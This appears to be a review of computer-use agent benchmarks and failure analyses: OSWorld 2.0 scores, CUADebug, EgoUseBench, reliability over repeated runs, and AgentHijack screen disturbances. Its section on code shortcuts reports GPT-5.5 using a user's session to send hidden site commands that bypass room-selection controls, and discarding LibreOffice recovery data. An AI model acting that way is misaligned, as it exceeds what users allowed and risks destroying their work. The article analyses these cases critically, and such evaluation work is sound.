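| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
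| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The OSWorld 2.0 figures come from the benchmark's own team, which ran all 108 tasks of the June release with a limit of 500 steps and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model grader. The top two models could send several actions at once, and Qwen ran without its reasoning mode.

The last four models are within about 3 points of each other on the short tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 has nearly twice the partial score of the other three on the long ones. Short tasks evidently don't test something that matters over hundreds of steps. The binary scores are less precise than they look, since the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only about eight tasks.

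Runs that fell short of full completion still earned a good deal of credit. Their average is

$$\frac{\text{partial} - \text{binary}}{1 - \text{binary}} = \frac{0.548 - 0.206}{1 - 0.206} \approx 0.43$$

so Claude Opus 4.8 earned 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete.

Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20%. Neither completed any of the 17 longest. Raising the step limit from 150 to 300 or 500 made little difference to GPT-5.5's results. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often people pass every check, so there is no human score to compare with the 20.6%.

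### The latest scores

Scores have risen a great deal since June, but companies report them for different versions of the benchmark. The table combines figures from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, the leaderboard of a data company that supported the project, and from Steel.dev, which tracks published results:

| Model | Binary | Partial | Release and tasks | Who reported it, and how it was graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
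| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August, modified tasks | Anthropic, modified grading by Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Release not stated | Snorkel AI, grader not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | August, offline subset | OpenAI, best effort setting, grader not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Release not stated | Snorkel AI, grader not stated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 69.2% | August, offline subset | Google, best of three runs, official evaluator |

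The offline subset leaves out tasks that need internet access. Claude Opus 5 shows how much these choices matter, because it has at least five partial scores:

- 77.7% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, at maximum effort.
- 75.4% in Anthropic's table for the August release, according to Vellum, an AI software company.
- 70.6% in an earlier Anthropic result, the average of five runs.
- 70.2% in a run by the benchmark's team on the offline subset, which OpenAI used for comparison.
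- 68.3% in another row of Snorkel AI's leaderboard, also at maximum effort.

The spread of more than 9 points is wider than the gap between the first and last models in the table. The binary scores in Snorkel AI's two rows differ even more, at 44.3% and 31.4%. Ranking the leading models by these figures would therefore be unreliable.

GPT-6 Astra scores 80.9% on OSWorld-2.1 in Google DeepMind's table, 8 points above its 72.6% here. The model is the same, so the change of version or settings probably explains the difference.

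Neither Snorkel AI nor Steel.dev lists an OSWorld 2.0 score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names vision among the improvements, but that doesn't show how many whole tasks the model can finish. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks. Only about a third of the exam's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, so these scores are poor evidence of how well the models operate such software.

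The best agents now complete roughly 40% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, about twice the share at launch. The failure analysis below is based on older models, and newer ones may fail less often or in different ways.

### Handled, blocked or untested

A final score doesn't show where an agent's reasoning failed, because different errors can leave the same final state, as with the notification switch in the mail program. An agent can also earn full credit without facing the difficulty the task was supposed to test.

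Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the trajectories of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. For each difficulty tagged in a task, they gave the run one of three labels:

- **Handled:** the agent reached the difficulty and got past it.
- **Blocked:** the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for an unrelated reason, or took a shortcut around it.

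One task uses Chrome's dinosaur game and is meant to test reactions to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 passed by adding a script to the page that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys. This result is labelled "untested". In a visa application task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, and it asked the user for a new certificate. It handled the difficulty but lost credit because of a fault in how the checker compared answers.

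From these labels, Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents' main weakness is handling hidden state. Agents have trouble finding information that nobody stated, keeping many items correct, choosing between conflicting sources and noticing changes. Yuan and colleagues say basic clicking and coding are rarely the problem.

They also describe the hidden-state difficulties as the lowest-scoring ones, but their own partial scores don't support that:

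| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 49.1% | 49.5% |
| Multi-item state tracking | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Implicit-state inference | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Conflict disambiguation | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Dynamic environment | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Multimodal editing | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Visual-spatial precision | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Tutorial following | 43.2% | 37.5% |

Scores on most hidden-state tasks are close to the average, and Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on the visual tasks. These averages are weak evidence either way, because a task can have 27 checks, only a few of which depend on the difficulty it is tagged with. The evidence that hidden state makes tasks harder comes from the labels and from reading individual runs.

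The claim about clicking also needs qualifying. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour in summaries of each run, and people verified the labels. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reading the screen or locating something on it in 46% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 53% and MiniMax M3 in 61%. These figures show that perception and grounding were still far from reliable in mid-2026, although agents can recover from such problems, so the problems may not have caused the failures. Agents also spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from errors and repairing them, so more small errors went uncorrected.

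### The reimbursement claim

In one task, the user has been to a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and asks the agent to claim the costs. A policy document gives an account code for each type of expense, receipts are in the inbox, and the bank's website confirms the charges. The user's employee number appears only in an earlier claim.

One receipt lists four nights at $461.50 each ($1,846.00), a service fee of $260.61, taxes of $247.38 and a total of $2,353.99. The agent has to pick out the total and match it to a bank charge.

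In a 493-step run, the agent read the policy at step 9, found the employee number at step 139 and checked the bank at step 249. It then wrote a script to assemble three supporting documents and submitted the claim. It earned 76% of the credit. It gave the wrong location for one daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments.

Yuan and colleagues attribute errors like these to details that change or get lost over a long run. That is plausible, since the agent had read the policy about 280 steps before it filled in the form. But the agent could also have entered the wrong location because it misread the policy at step 9.

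### The moving pop-up

Another user wants a Deluxe Suite at a Paris hotel. A moving pop-up offering $88 off covers part of the booking site. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the close button and clicks, but the pop-up has already moved. Three consecutive screenshots show it at the upper right, the lower left and the middle right.

The agent's perception and grounding can both be correct here. Its click would have worked at the moment of the screenshot.

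A slow agent can succeed despite the delay between screenshot and click if it gets lucky with a click or finds another way to continue, but it can't rely on either. Yuan and colleagues argue that no amount of reasoning can make up for this delay. Their claim is too strong, because they also report that Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout.

### The part built from a drawing

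The third case takes place almost entirely in FreeCAD, a program for designing mechanical parts. The agent gets an engineering drawing and a reference picture of a support bracket, and has to build the bracket as a 3D model. The drawing shows the part from several sides and labels its features with numbers. Reading it requires cross-modal inference, because the lines show where a hole is, a number gives its diameter, and the agent has to match the two across views.

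The agent read the hole pattern from the top view and wrote a Python script to build the shape. It compared the result with the reference picture, revised the script twice and exported the model after about 200 steps. The bracket looked right but earned only 35% of the credit. Most of the holes and the overall size were correct, but the main cylinder's diameter and a U-shaped slot were wrong.

A misread number would be a perception error, and a correct number attached to the wrong feature would be a fusion error. The agent could also have understood the drawing but made a mistake in the script. Giving it the same dimensions as a written list would help separate these explanations, because if the part then came out right, the script was not the problem.

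### Tasks that people find easy

Agents struggled with long tasks, and often with short ones too. Yuan and colleagues counted a task as easy for people if it takes under 30 minutes, and as easy for agents if five models averaged more than 70% of the credit. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard, meaning the models averaged below 30%.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this to what the tasks demand. A person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, or watch an edited video and see at once that something is wrong. An agent that sees only occasional screenshots can do neither reliably. Because these things take people almost no time, how long a person needs for a task is a poor measure of these difficulties.

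The explanation is sensible but rests on little data. The percentages are consistent with a group of only nine tasks, one easy for agents and four hard. The threshold for "easy" is also very high. Two of the five models averaged about 22% on the whole benchmark. If they did the same on a given task, the five-model average would be just under 70% even if the other three earned full credit.

The 25 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes provide better evidence. None of the four models in that comparison completed more than 24% of them, so task length can't be the only obstacle.

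### Code in place of the screen

GPT-5.5 avoided much of the interface. Yuan and colleagues report that 78% of its budget went to code, files and direct requests to applications. They counted code as its main method in 71% of runs, compared with 14% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 worked through the visible interface as a person would in 27% of runs, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Using scripts avoids a multimodal weakness when a file or database contains everything that matters. A script that reads a spreadsheet gets the exact value of every cell, including those off the screen, and can change 300 rows without misplacing a click. This is probably one reason GPT-5.5 had problems reading or locating things on the screen in only 20% of its runs. That low figure doesn't show that GPT-5.5 sees better, because it had fewer chances to misread anything.

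Code doesn't help an agent read information that exists only as a picture. In FreeCAD, the script could draw a cylinder to any precision, but the agent still had to read the cylinder's diameter from the drawing. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to black out every giant spider in a video of a game. It chose a suitable tool and wrote a script with 14 black boxes, each timed to a part of the clip. About eight seconds in, the box was on the right of the picture while the spider was on the left. The run earned 69% of the credit.

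Direct edits can also break the result. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 changed the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed a late message approving a purchase. In a presentation task, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the animation effects in a tutorial, but then produced a series of rendered pictures that looked similar when the user needed editable objects.

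These errors share a cause: a script that edits a file directly may ignore the application's rules and the information it holds, such as which rows to leave alone or what edits are unsaved. If an agent changes a file while the program has an older version open, the program's next save can erase the change. The agent could catch many of these mistakes by reopening the file in the application and looking at it, but it would then have to read the screen again.

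An agent can also reach the right result through an improper shortcut. When GPT-5.5 had trouble with the pop-up in the hotel booking, it searched the website's code for hidden commands and used the user's logged-in session to send one that opened the checkout. It then typed in the checkout page's address. It reached the correct final page and got full credit, but it had bypassed the site's controls for choosing a room. In a different task, it repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and then discarded the recovery data, which could have destroyed a real user's unsaved work.

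A high score earned by using code is therefore a poor predictor of performance on tasks where code has nothing to work on. A remote desktop, for example, may provide only a picture of the screen, with no files or page structure, so an agent that has learned to bypass the interface would have to read the screen and click instead.

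## Studies of where failed runs went wrong

To find out why a run failed, annotators read its trajectory, look for the earliest decisive error and assign it to a category. This error is the first mistake that made the run fail and that the agent never corrected. Suppose the agent in the mail program misjudges the storage bars at step 4, turns off Home's notifications at step 5 and reports success at step 6. An annotator would pick step 4 and call it a perception failure.

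Annotators can disagree about both the step and the category, so careful studies have two of them label the same runs separately. The percentage of matching labels can make agreement look better than it is, because two people who nearly always choose the commonest category will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of runs on which the annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

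Such studies measure what share of an agent's failures each cause accounts for. They leave out errors that didn't ruin the run, so they can't show how often the agent makes each kind of error. Yuan and colleagues found that some models had trouble reading the screen in about half of their runs on OSWorld 2.0, but many of those errors may not have made the run fail. A cause's share of failures can also rise while the error stays as common as before. If perception causes 10 of an agent's 40 failures and better planning prevents 20 of the others, perception's share rises from 25% to 50%.

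### Was it the agent's fault?

Some recorded failures are benchmark errors. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs that public benchmarks had marked as failed, 57 from OSWorld and 93 from four sets of web tasks. GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet read every trajectory with its screenshots. Two groups of people who had not seen the models' labels then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed.

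Dong and colleagues found that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts they checked (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the job but the checker rejected it. For example, an agent was marked as failed on WebArena after correctly listing five book recommendations. In the other 7 the task was broken, as when an OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Another 5 runs were unclear, which left 122 genuine failures. They didn't check any runs marked as passed, so the audit can't show whether benchmark scores are too low overall.

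The 15.3% is a rough figure. The two models agreed on 92.7% of verdicts, but most runs were genuine failures, so chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71. On the 104 reviewed runs, which include the hardest cases, one group of people judged 20.2% of the verdicts to be wrong, and the other group judged 13.5% to be wrong.

For the genuine failures, Dong and colleagues sorted the earliest decisive error into three tiers:

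| Tier | What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and specification | Broke a requirement of the task (18), kept planning without finding a new approach (20), relied on a feature that doesn't exist (5) | 43 (35.2%) |
| Execution and grounding | Chose the wrong place or control (9), misused a tool (6), lost earlier information (2) | 17 (13.9%) |
| Verification and feedback | Repeated an action that had no effect (36), stopped too early (8), missed or botched a check (4) | 48 (39.3%) |
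| Outside the tiers or unclear | | 14 (11.5%) |

In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues count this as a verification failure because the agent didn't notice that its clicks had no effect. If it had noticed but had no other idea, they would count it as a planning failure. Of the 122 failures, 56 involve some form of repetition, so the split between verification and planning failures depends heavily on guesses about what the agent had understood. The two models' agreement on causes, measured by kappa, was only 0.41.

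The scheme also has no category for misreading the screen. An agent that repeats a useless click may have failed to see that nothing changed, which is partly a perception problem. Failures that involve vision could therefore make up more than the 13.9% counted under execution and grounding.

### How far a run got before it failed

Most checkers give a failed run a score of zero, whether it failed near the start or near the end. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 Linux desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and the agent must complete each task's subgoals in order. For each step of the recorded runs, annotators noted which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress towards it or completed it. This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours.

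The labels mainly served to test a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then scored 14 models. The judge agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time on whether a subgoal was completed, compared with 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse than people at recognising progress, with an F1 score of 74.7 against their 94.1.

Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest score on OSWorld-Pro, 77.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, so the gap between the benchmarks is probably about 6 points for that model. MiniMax M3 falls much further, from 75.2% to 28.9%. Wang and colleagues compare scores from two different models: the 75.7% of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal, and Opus 4.8's 83.4%, which they describe as a score on the original OSWorld.

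These results for six of the models show differences that the total score hides:

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Clicks that made progress | Drags and pointer moves that did | Keyboard actions that did | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 8.7 | 32.2 |
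| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 88.0% | 44.9% | 93.0% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 complete almost the same share of tasks, but Sonnet 5 is much worse at dragging and spends four times as many steps on impossible subgoals. Their successful runs can also include wasted steps. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point took 59 steps unrelated to its goal.

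Failed runs also differ in how much they leave undone. Opus 5 completed 85.6% of feasible subgoals, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1%. If tasks have similar numbers of subgoals, Opus 5 missed about 59% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, compared with about 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 seems to get stuck earlier and then can't reach the later subgoals.

OSWorld-Pro categorizes actions by type, which gives only hints about the causes of failure. MiniMax M3 sometimes clicked beside the close button when trying to close a window, which is a grounding error. Other unproductive clicks may land accurately on a control that the model chose because of a bad plan or a misread label. The percentages for each type of action also depend on the judge's assessments of progress, which match the annotators' much less closely than its assessments of completion do.

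### Tracing a failure back to one step

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, looked for causes directly. They collected 204 failed OSWorld runs, 144 from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 30 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5, and had two researchers label each one:

| Category | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task reasoning and control | 110 | 53.9% |
| Perception | 36 | 17.6% |
| Grounding and interaction | 25 | 12.3% |
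| External problem or benchmark fault | 13 | 6.4% |
| Impossible task that the agent attempted anyway | 20 | 9.8% |

In one task, Claude had to make a line chart of monthly sales. At step 21, it reasoned that the "Points and Lines" style was already selected, but the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. Claude then produced a chart of unconnected points. Someone who looked only at the finished spreadsheet might blame a poor understanding of charts, but the trajectory shows that Claude misread a dialog.

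Before discussing their answers, the two researchers agreed on the category for 94.6% of runs and on the exact step for 85.8%. Agreement was much higher than in the audit by Dong and colleagues, but these two could see a machine's proposed diagnosis while they worked, which may have made their answers more alike.

A model did much worse at the same job. Zhang and colleagues built a debugging agent that chooses which steps to inspect and compares the screenshots from before and after each one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the analyst, the agent picked the right category for 53.5% of the 144 Claude runs. Always answering "reasoning and control", the correct category for 76 of the runs, would have been right for 52.8%. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the analyst, the agent picked the right category for 61.1%. With Gemini, it identified the exact step for 29.2% of the runs, and both the step and the detailed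 type of error for 19.4%.

Re-running the failed tasks can test whether each failure had a single root cause. Zhang and colleagues restarted each Claude run one step before the labelled error. Claude completed 20 of 144 tasks when given only the history of the earlier attempt, and 46 when also given the human diagnosis and correction. The diagnosis may not explain the whole gain, since the guided runs also received automatic descriptions of the screen after each action. Claude avoided its original error in 75 of the guided runs, so at least 29 of those failed because of later problems, which are missed when only the first decisive error is labelled.

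### Matching what a person sees to an item on a website

Suppose that someone wearing camera glasses is making a snack and asks an agent to put the tortillas they are using into an online shopping cart. The video shows part of the packet, and the website shows product pictures and descriptions. To pick the right product, the agent has to connect the two, which is a cross-modal inference. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *EgoUseBench*, built tasks of this kind on simulated versions of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. They ran the same 200 tasks in three settings:

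- **Computer-Use:** the agent gets no video, and a text instruction states exactly what the user wants.
- **Offline Ego Use:** the agent gets the whole recording and the user's original requests before it starts.
- **Online Ego Use:** the recording advances by 8 seconds with each step, and the scene or the user's request may change while the agent works.

Six models averaged 86.1%, 64.2% and 63.4% in these settings. The websites and goals were the same, so most of the drop comes from having to work out what the user wants from the video and the original requests. Giving the models the information gradually made little further difference on average.

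Chen and colleagues then had another model, gpt-6-luna, label the earliest uncorrected error in failed runs, with a person deciding some uncertain cases. For four of the models, the labels were:

| Error | Computer-Use | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking: chose an item that didn't fit the request, or rejected one that did | 74 (90.2%) | 111 (42.4%) | 112 (43.1%) |
| Intent: settled on an unclear reference or followed an outdated request | 0 | 103 (39.3%) | 91 (35.0%) |
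| Perception: contradicted what the video showed | 0 | 33 (12.6%) | 33 (12.7%) |
| State control: made an invalid action or didn't correct the website's state | 7 (8.5%) | 13 (5.0%) | 21 (8.1%) |
| Verification: wrongly judged the task complete | 1 (1.2%) | 2 (0.8%) | 3 (1.2%) |

The 90.2% for linking errors comes from the setting without video. An agent there can't contradict the video, and the instruction already makes the user's meaning clear, so linking is almost the only common error left. Adding live video raised the number of linking errors from 74 to 112, but their share fell by more than half because other kinds of error became possible.

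The figure also mostly reflects two of the four models. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-27B made 67 of the 74 linking errors, and GPT-6.1 Terra made two. The four models failed 130 times in this setting, and 48 of those failures have no label. If none of the 48 were linking errors, linking errors would account for 57% of all failures. The agents received the page's accessibility tree as well as a screenshot, so many of the 74 errors may be mismatches between a written request and a written product description, with no image involved.

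A run can also be scored as a success when the agent never established which item the user meant. In one task, the user wants the candy right next to a blue Airheads bag, but there is a different candy on each side. GPT-6.1 Terra asked which one the user meant. Three other agents picked the left one without asking and happened to be right. Chen and colleagues audited 78 successful runs in the online setting and found that in 69 of them, the agent made its final choice while the request could still have referred to more than one item.

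### The shares compared

The table below regroups the detailed labels under the four kinds of failure from the mail-program example, plus planning. EgoUseBench's linking errors count as fusion failures because the agent has to combine a request with a listing. Stopping too early and missing an action's effect both count as state-tracking failures.

| Kind of failure | Dong and colleagues, 122 failures | CUADebug, 204 failures | EgoUseBench without video, 82 failures | EgoUseBench online, 260 failures |
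|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | No category | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Fusion | No category | 7% | 90% | 43% |
| Grounding | 7% | 12% | No category | No category |
| State tracking | 41% | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Planning and following the request | 35% | 40% | 0% | 35% |
| Other or unclear | 16% | 16% | No category | No category |

For ordinary desktop work, CUADebug gives the most useful estimate, because its categories cover every kind of failure and people assigned the labels. Perception, fusion and grounding together account for about 30% of its failures, and state tracking for another 14%. The 7% for fusion is uncertain, because only one of the 15 runs is labeled "cross-modal misbinding". In the other 14, the agent read the screen correctly but misunderstood what it meant for the task.

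Much of the disagreement between the columns comes from how each study defines its categories. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, had people label 579 failed runs and allowed several labels for each. Planning and reasoning errors appear in 86% of the runs, but this category includes stopping too early and repeating actions, which Dong and colleagues call verification failures. If Dong and colleagues had counted those two groups as planning errors, the planning share in their audit would have been 71% instead of 35%. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) has a separate category for failures where an agent doesn't realise that a hidden operation is available, which other studies would probably call planning errors.

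Where runs fail also depends on the tasks, as the two EgoUseBench columns show for the same four models. *ElderBench* (2026) tests phone agents on requests from older adults, many of which leave part of the goal unstated. Of 63 failures by the agent AutoGLM, 57.1% came from misunderstanding the request or the agent's own limits, and only two came from misreading the screen or acting on it incorrectly.

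Models also fail in different ways on the same benchmark. In CUADebug, grounding and interaction errors caused 8% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failures, 20% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 27% of Qwen 3.5's. Claude accounted for 144 of the 204 runs, so the overall distribution mostly reflects Claude's errors. All three models are older than today's leading models. If newer models had improved only in planning, perception and grounding errors would make up a larger share of their failures.

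Labels assigned by models may also undercount perception errors. Sun and colleagues tested how well 27 models judge whether a run succeeded. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed 5% to 7%. On the hardest runs, judges missed failures caused by perception more often than failures caused by planning. The judges only had to decide between success and failure, so the result may not fully apply to naming a cause. But it could apply in cases like the line chart, where Claude wrote in its reasoning that the right style was selected. A judge that relied on this text would have had no reason to suspect a perception error.

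## Repeated runs and disturbed screens

An agent that completes 80% of a benchmark's tasks might fail every task a fifth of the time, or it might fail the same fifth of the tasks every time. The average score is the same, but a user could learn which tasks to give the second agent, while the first could fail on any of them. Evaluators distinguish the two by running each task several times from the same starting point. Repeated runs show how much the outcome varies without any deliberate change, but they don't explain the variation. Other evaluators disturb the screen or the request and measure how far success falls. This ties the loss to a particular change, though one change can affect perception, planning and judgment together.

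### One success, or success every time

If an agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$ in each run, and the runs are independent, two measures over $N$ tasks are

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Pass@k is useful when someone can check the results and keep a good one. If an agent does the same job every week with nobody checking, pass^k is the more relevant measure.

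For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on average, both depend heavily on how its failures are distributed:

| Distribution of failures | At least 1 of 3 | All 3 | At least 1 of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 99.2% | 51.2% | Nearly 100% | 10.7% |
| 60% of tasks always succeed, 40% succeed half the time | 95.0% | 65.0% | Nearly 100% | 60.0% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, 20% never do | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

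In practice, agents fail consistently on some tasks and intermittently on others. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of visual software engineering, gave GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each web task. Its average success rate was 67.6%. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed 31% of them all three times and failed 3% all three times. It actually completed 61.1% all three times and failed 25.0% all three times, so most of its failures were on tasks it never completed. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 36 tasks, which would make them rough estimates.

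Models can rank differently depending on how success is measured across repeated runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi K3 completed 93.89% of them at least once, the highest share of any model, but only 17.60% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate (58.31%) but second by the share of tasks completed in all 20 runs (46.89%). About four fifths of its successful runs were therefore on tasks it never failed.

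A user may also care about reliability across similar jobs rather than identical ones. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten versions of each task type in ServiceNow, a system for running company services. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working through the web interface, succeeded 72.7% of the time but handled all ten versions of only 15.6% of the task types. Most published scores can't show such differences. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only average success, often from a single run.

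### Errors over 300 steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability $q$, errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, its chance of getting through 300 steps is $q^{300}$:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05, \qquad 0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$$

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises the success rate from about 5% to 74%. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but undoes nine out of ten of its errors also succeeds about 74% of the time.

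Many errors are also harmless, such as opening the wrong menu and closing it again, and errors tend to cluster on hard tasks. If an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half, its average is still 99%, but it completes about 37% of the tasks because it finishes most of the easy half.

Agents can also do worse than the formula predicts, because later steps may be harder than the early ones used to estimate $q$. By then, the harness may have dropped an old screenshot, or the agent may be working from false information, as in the six-click episodes, which one false value usually ruined. If success per step is 99% for the first 150 steps and 98% for the rest, about 1% of runs succeed. Completion falls with task length on OSWorld 2.0, but longer tasks are also more complicated, so the fall doesn't measure compounding alone.

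### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents' results vary between repeated runs on OSWorld. Over ten runs, GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. The other experiments used three runs per task and examined chance, ambiguous instructions and changing plans as possible sources of the variation.

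To test the role of chance, the researchers removed the randomness from the output of three small open models. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. When each model also had to follow the same plan in every run, written before the first, the share rose back to 21.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B but fell to 16.9% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

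Runs of the same task ended differently even when the model had no randomness. Such a model gives the same output for the same input, so the differences must have begun in the computer it was operating, perhaps with a page that loaded slightly later.

For three stronger models, the researchers tried several other changes. The table gives the share of tasks completed in all three runs:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
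|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Desktop looks different in two of the runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instruction | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instruction and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
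| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

The changed desktops had different icons, cursor sizes, dock positions and time zones, and one had different wallpaper. These changes were not supposed to affect the tasks. Only Claude's loss was statistically significant. This is the only part of the study that suggests a problem with perception or grounding, although a moved dock could instead have led an agent to change its plan.

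Clarifying the instruction helped more, but the problems grouped under "ambiguity" differed. One instruction was to make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, as a person easily could have, but the checker required the change for all documents. Another task asked for five addresses in Shenzhen, but its checker accepted only three, so the clarified version corrected the benchmark's error by asking for three. A third clarification supplied the web address of a researcher's profile and an exact list of what to copy from it, which also made the task easier.

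Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 write these clarifications from the checking code, and corrected 25 of the 361 by hand. The simulated user who explained failures also knew what the code checked for. When Claude turned off screen dimming, as the instruction asked, this user told it to change a different setting, which it named exactly. The gains are therefore an upper estimate of what asking a real user would achieve. Retries have a similar problem, because an agent in real use is seldom told that it has failed.

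The evidence on whether changing plans makes agents more consistent is mixed. A second model compared successful and failed runs, knowing which were which, and wrote a plan for the next attempts. GPT-5 and Kimi became more consistent, but Claude became less so at first. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude's consistency fell because it often works through code, whose effects may not appear in the screenshots that the second model compared.

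None of these experiments tested whether the agents read the screen correctly, so the study doesn't show how much of the variation comes from multimodal errors. A model that only just reads a label correctly in one run could misread it in the next, and the difference would look like chance.

### Pop-ups, small screenshots and competing windows

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, applied nine disturbances to the 369 OSWorld tasks, using agents that saw only screenshots. The general-purpose models did so badly even on clean screens that their losses say little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, completed 4.23%. The two best agents were specialists in computer use:

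| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B: tasks completed | Loss in points | UI-TARS-72B-DPO: loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean screen | 24.2% | | |
| Pop-up | 10.3% | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| Screenshot at half width and height | 11.7% | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| Fifty red stars on the screen | 23.3% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Subtitle across the screen | 22.8% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Another application open | 19.3% | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Stray click at the third step | 22.5% | 1.7 | 7.9 |
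| All windows minimised at the third step | 20.8% | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| No network | 22.0% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Locked screen | 10.5% | 13.7 | 13.0 |

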